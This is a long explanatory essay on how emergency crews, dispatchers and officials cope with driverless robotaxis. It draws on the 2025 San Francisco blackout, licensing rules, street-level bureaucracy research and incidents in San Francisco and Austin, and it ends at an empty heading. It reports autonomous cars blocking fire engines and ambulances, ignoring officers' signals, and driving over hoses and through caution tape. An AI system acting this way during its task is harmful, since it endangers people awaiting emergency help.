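# How bystanders and officials outside the loop come to govern deployed autonomous systems

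## Who has to cope with an autonomous system without having chosen it?

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Robotaxis, cars that carry paying passengers with no human driver on board, stood still at darkened intersections. They belonged to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get vehicles moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing. Eventually the mayor, Daniel Lurie, personally contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company take its cars off the streets.

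The dispatcher on hold had not ordered a ride, did not work for Waymo and had no controls over its cars. Third parties like this are people whom an autonomous system affects but who do not build, operate, supervise or use it. Many are bystanders, with no official role, such as pedestrians, other drivers and residents. Others are officials who encounter the system through their work, including the front-line public employees whom political scientists call street-level bureaucrats. Customers who dislike robotaxis can stop hailing them, but a dispatcher has to deal with one that is blocking a street.

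### In, on and outside the loop

Engineers often describe human control of a machine by a person's position relative to the "loop", the repeating cycle in which the machine senses its surroundings, decides and acts. A person in the loop makes at least one decision that the machine must wait for. A person on the loop watches the machine and can step in, but the machine does not wait for them. A person outside the loop has no designed role in supervising or controlling the machine.

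In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, asks who is supposed to notice a problem. Koopman does not use the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop", but this test makes them easier to tell apart. If a person must notice the problem and intervene, that person is a supervisor, which corresponds to being on the loop. If the machine must notice it and request help, the person who answers is a decider, and is in the loop for as long as the request lasts.

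Koopman also lists people who drive the vehicle, respond to incidents, stand by on call and maintain the equipment. A remote employee dealing with a crash may call in municipal emergency crews, so firefighters who don't work for the company can end up doing work that its robotaxi fleet depends on.

| Role | Relation to the vehicle | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The company that runs the fleet and answers for it | Designs the loop |
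| Remote assistant | Advises the vehicle from a distance | In the loop, one request at a time |
| Remote driver | Steers, brakes or accelerates from a distance | In the loop while driving |
| Passenger | Chose the ride | A user, so not a third party |
| Bystander | Shares the street with the vehicle | Outside the loop |
| Official at the scene or on the phone | Has a job to do that the vehicle may help or hinder | Outside the loop, with growing exceptions |
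| Official in an office | Plans streets, handles complaints or issues permits | Outside the loop, sometimes with legal power over the operator |

The exceptions in the table come from recent law. Since July 2026, California has required companies to staff an emergency telephone line and answer calls within 30 seconds, and emergency officials can now direct a company to move a vehicle. A police officer who uses such a channel has a small role designed into the system, which the dispatcher of December 2025 lacked. The same person can also change roles during a day, as when a firefighter works around a stalled robotaxi in the afternoon and later rides home in one.

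### How the car drives and when it calls for help

In a robotaxi's driving software, perception turns the readings of cameras and other sensors into an estimate of what is nearby, such as a cyclist, a red light or a police officer with a raised hand. Planning then picks a path and a speed. A failure can start in either. In November 2026 Waymo issued a recall over intersections where people direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions and something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A human driver who loses sight of an officer will usually assume that the last signal still holds, but software needs a rule for that moment. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, expects many more such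 cases, because driving is partly a social activity in which people wave each other through and improvise an order when the lights fail.

When the software cannot settle a situation alone, the operator provides remote assistance, in which company staff advise the vehicle or answer calls about it from a distance. At Waymo, the vehicle sends a request, an agent replies with information or a suggested path, and the software accepts or rejects the suggestion. Nobody watches a given car continuously. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any one time for a fleet of 3,000, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is more than 40 vehicles per agent.

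Companies differ in whether their staff can drive a car remotely. In letters that the Office of Senator Markey (2026) published, Tesla wrote that its staff can, as a last resort, take direct control of a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo wrote that it has no remote drivers and that it had never used its one comparable tool, which moves a stopped car off a high-speed road at 2 miles per hour, outside training. California's rules now make the same distinction between remote drivers, who do some or all of the driving in real time, and remote assistants, who supply advice or revised goals.

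All seven companies that Senator Markey's staff questioned refused to say how often their cars need remote help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report on the inquiry. State data have since filled part of this gap. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 161,824 stops in California between July and September 2026 in which Waymo's remote team helped a car, or about 4.9 per thousand miles. This figure probably understates how often the cars request help, since Waymo says its software resolves most requests before an agent replies.

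Companies and critics disagree about whether remote assistants share responsibility for safety. The industry says they have none, because the software keeps control and can reject bad advice. Koopman replies that if an answer can change what the car does, the person giving it shares responsibility for the result, and if no answer could change anything, there was no reason to ask. Senator Markey's staff cite a case, documented by federal crash investigators, that supports Koopman's argument. A Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

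The blackout further supports Koopman's view. Waymo (2026) told state regulators that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent before crossing and wait for the reply. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed their usual volume. Replies slowed, some cars stayed where they were, and traffic built up behind them. The remote agents were fully in the loop, whatever their job title, because a car could be stuck in an intersection until one of them replied.

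Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. A total of 829 of its vehicles operated there during those hours. In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, so at most 63 required someone to retrieve the vehicle. Waymo says ordinary congestion and other drivers caused some of the stops, so the total overstates the effect of the dead traffic lights. The company knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand.

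Waymo built this system to handle requests sent by the car, so a dispatcher dealing with a blocked street needs a different line. At Waymo, a specialist team in the United States handles that work and deals with police, collisions and towing.

When a driverless vehicle cannot safely continue, its software should bring it to a stable, stopped state called a minimal risk condition. Several companies told Senator Markey's staff that their cars do this if they cannot reach a remote assistant in time, typically by pulling off to the side of the road. But a car cannot always get to the side of the road. California uses the term "vehicle immobilization" for a driverless vehicle that is stuck in an active traffic lane until a human at the scene or a remote driver moves it. Stopping lowers the risk that the car will hit something, but a stopped car can still delay a fire engine.

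### Who licenses what

Three agencies share authority over robotaxis in California. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety nationwide. It does not issue operating permits, but it requires companies to report crashes, investigates defects and oversees recalls. For a robotaxi, a recall usually means a software update rather than a physical repair. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a June letter to Waymo, acknowledges one such recall.

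The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may put autonomous vehicles on the state's public roads, and under what conditions. It grants separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates passenger service in these vehicles, as it does in other hired cars. To get CPUC approval for driverless service, a company must submit a map of the area that the DMV has approved.

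In August 2026 the CPUC approved Waymo's expansion into a territory of 18 counties. That November the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. Waymo then filed a recall with NHTSA over closed freeway lanes. San Francisco, whose dispatchers had made the 31 calls, grants none of these permits. Texas is introducing licensing and mandatory emergency response plans after robotaxis blocked first responders there (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026).

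The November recalls each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently Waymo's entire US fleet, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. That is the most recent count, and it is half as many again as in February. In October Waymo was operating in 15 American cities and planned to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to KSL's *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*. Counts for individual cities are only estimates. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, relays Bloomberg figures of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 300 in Austin, Texas, where Tesla has also run a service since June 2025.

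Waymo completed about 51,000 rides a day in California alone in September 2026. Ride totals include customers but not the people the cars passed, delayed or let through.

### From coping to governing

From here on, governing a deployed system means changing how it behaves or where it may operate. This covers a regulator who closes the freeways to a fleet, and it would cover a website owner who shuts out an AI agent, a program that pursues goals by taking actions online. A bus driver who steers around a stalled robotaxi and a firefighter who pushes one to the kerb are coping with the system, not governing it. They have solved the problem for the moment, but the next car will do the same thing in the same place.

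Third parties can go beyond coping in four ways. The most direct is to act on the spot, though the effect is usually the shortest-lived. An officer's raised hand stops one car. In 2023, activists in San Francisco found that placing a traffic cone on a robotaxi's hood would immobilize it. CarScoops' *Firefighters Had To Cone Off The Fire* (2026) reports that firefighters have also used cones, to fence off a blaze that a robotaxi had already driven into. These actions don't change the software or the permit, so their effect ends when the cone is removed.

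Once someone records an encounter, people who were not there can use the record. A single dispatcher's log, 911 call or video may have no effect, but an agency that holds many can look for a pattern. NHTSA announced in July 2026 that it had found a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders, and it demanded that the manufacturers solve the problem (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*).

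Contesting a system means taking an objection to someone with the power to decide. San Francisco's county transportation authority did this in January 2023, when it urged the CPUC to turn down Waymo's plan for paid rides across the city, citing 911 calls about blocked traffic and erratic driving. Such objections often fail at first. That August the commission approved round-the-clock commercial service for Cruise, then Waymo's main rival in the city.

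Rule-making has the widest reach, because a rule binds every vehicle in a fleet and usually every company. In 2024, California's legislature passed AB 1777 in response to concerns from San Francisco's public safety officials. Among other things, the law lets emergency officials send a company an electronic message telling it to keep its vehicles out of an area. In October 2026, the state added fines for companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). Legislators and agencies write these rules in response to complaints and evidence from third parties.

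It can be hard to tell whether an outsider's action governed anything. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm on the day of the blackout, and attributes the decision to conditions on the streets. Mayor Lurie's call may have sped up the withdrawal or made no difference. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dead traffic lights, and a way to mark a whole district as blacked out. Those changes alter how the fleet behaves, but the company had its own reasons to make them.

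People who cope with an autonomous system can also make it harder to govern. When a passer-by or police officer quickly clears a stalled car, the incident may go unrecorded and never reach the agency that could act on it. Until California rewrote its reporting rules in April 2026, the DMV learned of immobilized vehicles only from social media and the news. The transportation authority had warned of the same gap in 2023, noting that most reports came from late at night, when few people were around to see a stopped car, and that many who did see one would not have thought to call 911.

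## What does research on street-level bureaucracy explain?

A firefighter who finds a robotaxi blocking the road has to decide what to do before there is time to ask a supervisor. Political scientists have studied decisions like this for half a century, mostly in schools, welfare offices and police patrols. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) argued that the public employees who make these decisions are policy makers, whatever their rank. Police officers, for example, decide whom to arrest and whose behavior to overlook. Each small decision determines how the government treats the person affected, and together these decisions add up to the agency's behavior.

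Lipsky wrote mainly about teachers, police officers, judges and social workers. EBSCO's *Street-level bureaucracy*, a reference article, includes firefighters too.

### How routines become policy

Lipsky's argument starts with discretion, the freedom to choose among lawful or tolerated courses of action. Managers often try to reduce discretion by writing more rules, but this can increase it. Police officers cannot make an arrest for every offense they see in a shift, so a longer list of offenses gives them more to choose from. Much of the work is also too complicated to script. The public wants officials to be flexible and compassionate as well as impartial, which requires someone to look at the particular case.

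Street-level bureaucrats rarely have time to look closely at a case. One court that Lipsky cites dealt with 72% of its cases in a minute or less each. Adding staff helps little, because demand grows to meet the supply. When American cities introduced the 911 emergency number, they received so many new requests for help that New York at one point ran a campaign urging people to call less.

The goals of street-level work tend to be vague or conflicting, and managers struggle to measure how well workers meet them. Managers count what they can, and workers adjust their behavior to what is counted. Police can fill a month's quota of traffic tickets in a day, or lower the reported rate of serious crime by recording burglaries as larcenies.

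Most clients have no real choice about dealing with the agency. A suspect cannot pick another police force, and a poor patient may have no other clinic. Since these people cannot leave, the agency loses little by disappointing them.

Under such conditions workers cannot treat every case on its merits, so they develop routines. They ration their time, sort people into types and lower their expectations of what the job can achieve. Lipsky's central claim is that these routines effectively become the policy, because the public experiences the law only through them. Military draft boards, for example, worked under general regulations, but their routines favored men from relatively affluent families over men from working-class families.

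Routines can also help clients in ways the rules forbid. For a long time, American veterans' hospitals could not treat outpatients, except for care such as blood tests before an expected admission. Lipsky infers that doctors used this exception to treat patients they did not expect to admit. After the hospital system began to permit outpatient care, the pre-admission list at one hospital fell from 122 patients to 73 within five months, and 51 patients transferred directly to the new program.

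Lipsky's analysis applies only under the working conditions described above, and he names patrol officers on traffic duty among the workers who may exercise little discretion. But waving cars through a junction is routine only as long as every driver understands the wave, and an officer has to improvise when a robotaxi fails to respond.

### What workers do under pressure

Later researchers have tried to classify these responses, which they call coping. *Coping During Public Service Delivery* (Tummers, Bekkers and colleagues, 2015) reviewed studies published between 1981 and 2014 and sorted the ways of coping into three families. Workers move towards clients when they bend a rule or work overtime for them. They move away from clients by rationing service, as when a police officer tells someone to come back tomorrow because the office is busy. They move against clients through aggression or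 by applying a rule rigidly.

Helping was the most common response overall, which contradicts the stereotype of the lazy official, but police were an exception. *Street-level bureaucrats help clients, even in difficult circumstances* (Tummers, 2015), a summary of the same project, reports that 41% of the examples of police coping were moves against clients and 37% were moves towards them. For teachers, the figures were 6% and 69%. These percentages describe examples in published studies, so they partly reflect what researchers chose to look at.

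A newer review, *Revisiting coping mechanisms on the street-level* (2025), covers 165 studies and adds a family of coping behavior called "moving with clients", in which workers involve clients in solving their own problems. It also finds that organizational and environmental factors are associated with most coping behavior, while personal factors mostly are not. If that holds for emergency crews, their treatment of robotaxis should depend more on staffing, training and dispatch than on whether a particular firefighter likes the technology.

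Officials' use of discretion follows patterns that none of them chose. Pokharel (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, models discretion as a limited budget. In this model, a worker can override the official priorities only so often, and should do so when the expected benefit passes a threshold that varies with circumstances. In Pokharel's data, overrides peak on Mondays and early in the fiscal year, so a client's chance of an exception may depend partly on the date.

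All this research concerns how workers treat their clients, and a robotaxi is not a client. When a fire crew shoves a stalled robotaxi aside to reach a burning house, the client is whoever is in the house. In the terms of the coping research, the crew is moving towards that client, and the car is one more demand on the crew's time.

### Where discretion goes when software decides

By 2002, some large Dutch agencies had largely left decisions about people to machines, which Lipsky had thought society was not prepared to do. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced the change in student grants and traffic fines. Grant officials had once known many applicants personally and had enormous leeway. For example, a head of department who saw a student arrive by car could decide that anyone with a car was able to pay for an education.

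Computers took over this work in stages from the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s, officials did little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal, an arrangement that Bovens and Zouridis call a screen-level bureaucracy. They saw a system-level bureaucracy emerging next, in which software handles routine cases from start to finish and an official reviews a case only if the citizen objects.

Speeding fines changed in a similar way. A Dutch police officer who stopped a speeding driver could give only a warning if the driver seemed likely to take it seriously. After a reform in 1990, cameras photographed license plates and a central agency's computers issued fixed fines. Prosecutors had been able to reduce a fine if a traffic sign was missing, but the new law didn't allow this.

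Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion has moved to software designers. Someone has to decide what a vague term in a statute means before a computer can apply it, and that choice affects everyone whose case the system handles. The designers of the student grant system built in an interpretation of the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court rejected it.

Automation has since gone much further. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers made 77% of Dutch decisions on child benefit in 2014 and decided some 90% of the 11 million tax returns that citizens submit each year. But it also cites research in which front-line staff kept some discretion, hidden from the managers who relied on the system's reports. Its claims cover only agencies that process large numbers of similar cases, not police or schools.

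Robotaxis extend this shift to driving. A human taxi driver decides on the spot whether to squeeze past a double-parked van or back up for a fire engine. For robotaxis, engineers have made many of these decisions in advance for the whole fleet. But those engineers work for a company, and a motorist stuck behind one of its cars has no appeal procedure like the one open to a Dutch student.

Deciding in advance works badly for cases nobody foresaw. In *Street–Level Algorithms*, Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019) apply that term to software that makes decisions directly about people, such as whether a video may earn advertising money. They argue that a person, such as a police officer, can recognize an unfamiliar situation, think about what the rule is for and adjust before acting, whereas a trained classifier applies the dividing line it already has. The classifier's developers can redraw that line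 only afterwards, and often only once someone has noticed a mistake.

One of their cases is YouTube, whose software withholds advertising income from videos it classes as sexually explicit. It gave this label to videos by transgender creators, although discussing gender identity is not the same as discussing sex. When creators removed the word "transgender" from a title and changed nothing else, the video could earn money again. YouTube eventually apologized for the system's mistakes.

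Alkhatib and Bernstein compare the software with police who supervise street performers. An officer who comes across a new kind of act can work out whether the rules were meant to stop it. They argue that more training data would not give software the same ability, because culture keeps producing cases that past data do not contain. They recommend better appeals, in which people could see which earlier cases the system had treated as similar and explain why theirs is different.

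The theory fits robotaxi recalls well, because Waymo issued its recall over hand-directed traffic only after a collision. It fits remote assistance less well, because a car that stops and requests advice gets human judgment before the decision. But this works only if the car detects that something is unusual, and Alkhatib and Bernstein warn that algorithms often make their worst mistakes with high confidence. The contrast with people is also weaker for newer AI systems that reason in words before acting, though they too can fail to recognize that a case is new.

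Some researchers who study AI in city government expect software to reduce officials' discretion by automating judgment, while others expect it to increase discretion by giving staff better information. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, conclude that AI redistributes discretion among levels of government. In Valencia, Spain, software flags possible irregularities in public contracts, and civil servants decide how to respond to each alert.

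In the Harvard Kennedy School interview *How AI can empower city workers make decisions*, Goldsmith describes a shift towards supervisors, who could once check only a small sample of inspections but can now use AI to look for patterns across a whole team, such as one inspector who gives warnings where others issue fines. Goldsmith hopes this oversight will let cities trust front-line workers with more freedom. The argument is mainly conceptual, with cases chosen to illustrate it, so it shows what cities could do with AI more than what usually happens.

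This research also assumes that the city chose the software and can inspect the records. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (2026) finds that many municipal AI systems already operate in a regulatory grey area, even though cities deploy them for their own purposes. A fire department has even less control over a robotaxi, because it did not order the car and the company holds the car's data.

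### The firefighter as bureaucrat and as client

Discretion is the part of the theory that best fits a fire crew. A crew that finds a stalled robotaxi in its way can push the car, go around it or call the company, and has to choose quickly while people wait for help. The Hustle's *Where there's smoke, there's an autonomous vehicle blocking a fire* reports that Jeanine Nicholson, then San Francisco's fire chief, said firefighters could not be watching a driverless car when they had "ladders to throw". In Lipsky's account, this kind of pressure on workers' attention produces routines.

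The car's ownership is harder to fit into Lipsky's account. The workers he describes work for the agency that provides the service, so a shortcut that enough of them adopt changes the service. If every fire crew in San Francisco adopts the same way of dealing with robotaxis, the fire department has changed, but the cars still belong to a private company with its own managers and priorities.

A welfare official who bends an eligibility rule is deciding how that rule applies to the applicant. A firefighter who encounters a robotaxi is usually following orders about the fire, not applying a policy about robotaxis, and treats the car as an obstacle, much like a fallen tree. In California, police can report a driverless vehicle's traffic violation to its manufacturer in a "notice of noncompliance". An officer deciding whether to write one comes closer to Lipsky's description, because the officer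 is deciding how to apply a rule to the car.

Lipsky's workers can also reward and punish the people they deal with, who usually cooperate because they know this. The Dutch officer who let a driver off with a warning was relying on the driver to remember it. A reprimand has no effect on a robotaxi, and a raised hand works only if the car's software recognizes the gesture. An officer may be able to reason with a remote assistant, but doing so takes time and requires going through a company's telephone system. American Police Beat's *San Francisco votes to expand autonomous vehicle services* (2023) quotes a fire official who wanted the companies' technology to deal with crews directly, without "multi-layers of bureaucracy between us".

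That complaint suggests that the firefighter is more like Lipsky's clients than his bureaucrats. The firefighter did not choose the service, cannot avoid it and has to deal with an organization that loses no fares when a fire crew is unhappy. Lipsky observed that agencies whose clients cannot leave learn to manage complaints, which is far easier than changing policy in response.

The companies' first response in San Francisco fits this pattern. American Police Beat reports that firefighters wanted cars that were better at recognizing an emergency, but Waymo and Cruise proposed training programs for first responders, which would have left much of the adjusting to the firefighters. Nicholson objected that it was not the firefighters' job "to babysit their vehicles".

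The comparison with clients has limits, because a fire chief has an authority with regulators that a welfare applicant lacks, and a robotaxi company needs permits from the state. This gives fire departments some power over the company, but a crew in the street cannot use it to move the car.

### When does a workaround govern anything?

Alkhatib and Bernstein point out that police who never ticket drivers for going slightly over the speed limit have in effect raised it. This works because drivers notice what officers tolerate and adjust. A robotaxi fleet does not adjust when firefighters push one of its cars to the kerb, so the firefighters are coping with the fleet rather than governing it.

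Lipsky's argument can support a broader use of the word "govern". For residents of a blocked street, the city's policy on stalled robotaxis is whatever the crew routinely does, whether that is diverting traffic, waiting for the company's tow truck or moving the car. This is true even if nobody at city hall has written a policy. That is a good reason to say that crews govern the street around the car, but not that they govern the fleet, because the company's software and permit stay the same.

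A routine reaches the fleet only if someone records or adopts it. A fire department can turn one crew's method into a standing procedure, which binds other crews and gives the department something definite to present to a company or regulator. In the veterans' hospitals, patients at first depended on finding a doctor willing to stretch the pre-admission exception. They no longer had to once the hospital system adopted the practice and permitted outpatient care.

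The company may keep the record itself, as Waymo did during the blackout of December 2025. Its engineers can then learn from a fire crew's workaround even if no public agency hears of it. The company decides whether the problem deserves a change to the software, and the crew may never learn what it decided. In that case the firefighters' evidence gives them influence, but "governing" is too strong a word for it.

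Lipsky also noticed that workers' unofficial shortcuts can keep an organization running even when they break its rules. Crews that clear stalled robotaxis may help the companies in the same way, by keeping failures short enough for the public to tolerate. A fire department that wants the cars to change therefore has a reason to record both the incidents its crews handle well and those that end badly.

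Such records can easily leave out the crew's work. Goldsmith and Yang describe a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar of subsidy allocation in the Netherlands, where monitoring software captured social workers' decisions but not how much discretion they had used. Similarly, an incident log entry that reads "vehicle moved" omits what the crew tried first, how long that took and who was waiting for help in the meantime.

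## What happens when a driverless car meets an emergency crew?

In the San Francisco Fire Department's *Unusual Occurrence* reports of 2022 and 2023, officers told their chief how they had tried to get driverless cars out of the way, often with timings. One early case happened shortly after 4 am on 5 April 2022. Engine 12 was heading for a fire with its lights and siren on when it came up behind a garbage truck whose driver had got out to collect trash. The engine would normally have gone around the truck, but a Cruise car with nobody in the driver's seat came the other way and stopped directly alongside the truck, blocking the gap. The engine was stuck until the garbage collector ran back and moved the truck.

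American drivers learn to pull over and stop when they hear a siren, so the Cruise car did nearly the right thing. A human driver would probably have gone another car's length before stopping.

### How a safe stop becomes an obstruction

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a survey from two University of California campuses, traces such cases to how engineers have defined safety. Driving software estimates its confidence in what its sensors detect, its predictions of where nearby objects will go next, and its planned path. When it can no longer drive safely, it falls back to a minimal risk condition, which engineers designed to prevent collisions.

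Stopping is the correct response to a sensor failure on a wide, quiet road because other traffic can go around the car, but that reasoning doesn't apply where the car blocks the way. On 25 April 2023, a Waymo car facing an oncoming fire truck stopped within ten feet of it on Roanoke Street, which has a single lane between two rows of parked cars. A firefighter asked a remote employee to move the car into the adjacent driveway. The employee answered "yes, I understand", but the car stayed where it was, and the truck had to back out and take another street.

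Some of these stops were probably not minimal risk conditions in the strict sense. A car that pauses to yield or waits for a gap to finish a turn has detected no fault and will drive on when it can, but a crew outside the car cannot tell this kind of stop from a minimal risk condition.

The crew's presence may prolong the stop. On 21 March 2023, a Waymo car blocked a fire officer who was answering a call. It later pulled over, and the officer knocked on its window many times without getting a reply. The car drove off as soon as the officer stepped away. That May, another driverless car stopped in front of Station 36 as Engine 36 was leaving for an alarm. The crew got out and tried to make it move, but it left only after the engine had backed up into the station. Nobody outside the companies could see what the software was computing, but the pattern suggests a standoff in which the car waits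 for the people and vehicles around it to clear while they wait for it to move.

Cars also drove on when they should have stopped. In June 2022 one stopped in front of pressurized fire hoses, then accelerated to 10–15 miles per hour and drove over them. The following January a Cruise car kept rolling into a fire scene on Hayes Street while a firefighter shouted and banged on its hood. It stopped when the firefighter smashed a window, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. In March two Cruise cars drove through caution tape and into fallen trolley wires, which they dragged up the street on their roofs. The transit agency had already cut power to the wires at the crew's request.

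More cautious software might have kept the car off the hoses in June 2022, but it would not have helped Engine 12. To choose correctly between stopping and moving, a car's software has to detect what the crew wants.

### Reading human authority

At an emergency scene, instructions from the people in charge override the ordinary traffic rules. A police officer can wave cars through a red light, hold them in the middle of an intersection or send them down the wrong side of the road. Tandon and colleagues point out that human drivers work out what to do from uniforms, gestures, barricades and eye contact. Driving software is trained mostly on traffic that follows the standard rules, with few examples of emergency scenes.

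To obey a raised hand, a driverless car's software must detect the person, recognize that this person has authority over traffic, interpret the gesture and conclude that it is meant for this car. The planner must then give the gesture priority over the traffic light. If any step fails, the car will probably keep obeying the light.

Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) says that the company designed its cars to respond to first responders' customary instructions. But Lieutenant William White of the Austin police told a city hearing in April 2026 that officers had noticed driverless cars struggling with human traffic control since July 2023, The Austin Chronicle reported. He said the cars complied more with traffic signals than with the officers directing them.

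Crews also direct traffic with objects. Most drivers who see a hose lying across a street understand that the street is closed, even without a sign. In San Francisco, some driverless cars did not respond even to the signs. One fire official complained, in a note on an April 2023 report, that engine drivers could not be expected to set out cones or flares at every fire to educate the cars. In its July letter to developers, NHTSA (2026) similarly called the inability to detect and respond properly to emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a system that works as built but is inadequate for its task. The agency also rejected the defense that such scenes are rare "edge cases".

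The problem has continued since the letter. Woodard (2026), in *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By*, describes a November video from San Francisco in which a Waymo car tries to get around police cars running a traffic break, a maneuver in which officers hold back the traffic behind them.

### The steps to get a car moved

If the car won't respond to a gesture, someone has to move it. Under Waymo's guide, the crew first opens any door, which keeps the car from moving. If the doors are locked and they need to get in immediately, they break a window. They then contact Waymo by phoning a hotline, scanning a QR code near the side mirrors or pressing a button on the steering wheel. Waymo calls the steering wheel buttons "disengage buttons", but pressing one only starts a call.

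The responder then gives a name and agency, identifies the car if calling by phone, and supplies proof of identity if Waymo requests it. Finally, Waymo's staff authorize manual mode. Until they do, the gear selector and parking brake don't respond, so a firefighter in the driver's seat can't drive the car away. If the crew can't reach Waymo in an emergency, the guide tells them to use "appropriate means" to move the car and warns that this will probably damage its sensors.

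The identity check presumably exists to stop a thief from taking a car by pretending to be a police officer. But the normal procedure requires crews to talk to a company employee, and in 2023 San Francisco's crews had many different problems doing so. At one fire in March, a Cruise car's window took several minutes to roll down before anyone could talk to the company. In April, another Cruise car kept edging towards firefighters and a hose until the crew put a wheel chock against its front tire. The company's operator then took another eight to ten minutes to back the car out while a fire officer held up traffic.

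Reaching an employee did not always help. That same month, a Waymo representative refused to let a crew move a car blocking a narrow street and insisted on sending a technician. In May, another Waymo employee told the crew of Truck 5 that neither the company nor the firefighters could move a car that was stopping the truck from backing into its station. The car tried to close its window while a firefighter was leaning through it. The crew gave up and drove around the block, and the car then left by itself.

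On 5 June 2023, a Waymo car blocked the doors of Engine 2's station as the engine was leaving for an urgent medical call, and took more than two minutes to move. Two days later, another Waymo car blocked the same doors during another medical call, and the crew needed more than eight minutes to get the car into manual mode.

These failures happened before the 2025 guide, and the procedure has since improved. Jay Blazek Crossley, who runs a Texas nonprofit that campaigns for safer roads, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that police could now get into a driverless car and move it, which they could not do four years earlier. Waymo says it has trained more than 35,000 first responders in person at over 150 agencies.

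Zoox, a rival company, runs a car with no steering wheel, so an emergency crew can't use manual mode to drive it away. According to Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025), only the company's remote operators or its staff at the scene can switch off autonomous mode. If the car then can't move under its own power, the crew needs a tow truck, preferably a flatbed. When no Zoox employee is available to help, a vehicle with push bumpers may push the car aside, though this could damage the car's sensors. The car weighs 5,842 pounds, so a few firefighters probably couldn't push it by hand.

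### A flare in San Francisco

On 9 February 2023, an explosion in a garage started a deadly fire in San Francisco's Sunset District. A driverless Waymo car drove into the scene and began inching towards a hose that firefighters had just filled with water. Mission Local, drawing on body-camera video, reported that a police officer tried signals that would stop a human driver. He shouted at the car to stay. When it kept moving, he lit a flare and put it on the road in front of the car, expecting the smoke to stop it, but it did not.

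The officer then radioed a dispatcher and asked for someone to disable the car. "I don't trust this AI," he added. Eventually the police put the car in park themselves, in the middle of the intersection. The officer decided to leave it there, telling his colleagues that it was now "like a barricade."

Mission Local does not say how long this took. Waymo sent the site a long response about how its cars behave at emergency scenes, which the article links to but does not quote. Cruise, whose cars were involved in several of the other incidents, said it was proud of its safety record and had a "great relationship" with the fire department. One fire official said that officials liked the companies' representatives, but that the companies "do not have a good product".

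The officer could not send the car away, so he used it as a barricade where it stood. This was a clever way to cope, but it also shows how little he could do with the car.

### Two blockages in Austin

By 2026 police in Austin, Texas, had a procedure for dealing with driverless cars. Early on 1 March that year, a gunman killed three people and injured 15 outside a bar on West Sixth Street. The first 911 call came at 1:58 am. About eight minutes later a Waymo car, on its way to pick up a rider, stopped sideways across Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance.

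According to The Dallas Express, Waymo said the car detected a blocked road, began a U-turn, and yielded when an ambulance appeared while the car was halfway through the turn. A careful human driver might have made any one of these decisions, but together they left the car stopped across the ambulance's route.

People on the street pleaded with the car to go. About 30 seconds into a bystander's video, a police officer arrived and scanned the QR code with his phone. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that he took about 30 seconds to get into the car and nearly another minute, while talking to Waymo, to disengage the software and drive into a parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes. The ambulance crew found another route, and emergency medical officials said the delay had no significant effect on patient care.

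The video made the car on Nueces Street famous, but a second blockage minutes later may have been more serious. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances, and four or five Waymo cars were backed up at Sixth and Guadalupe with ambulances waiting behind them. Police and firefighters tried for several minutes to wave the cars south, but the cars moved only after someone contacted Waymo's remote assistance. In The Austin Chronicle's account, the officials' assurance about patient care covers only the Nueces Street blockage.

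Austin expects companies to keep their cars about 1,000 feet from a major emergency. Roger Patterson, an emergency medical commander, said the zone Waymo's cars avoided that night was much smaller. Council member Paige Ellis said the zone took effect about half an hour after dispatchers requested it. Waymo disputes the delay. It told Fox 7 Austin that it set up its first zones as soon as the city told it about the incident, and enlarged them as the city clarified the scale (*Austin 6th Street shooting*). Both sides seem to agree that the first zone was too small.

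Waymo did not attend the city's public hearing in April. It said it had already answered officials' questions and given them a "detailed and confidential overview", including planned improvements to its emergency procedures. The overview may well have helped those officials, but because it was confidential, crews in other cities who will deal with the same software can't learn from it.

### Three and a half minutes in Dallas

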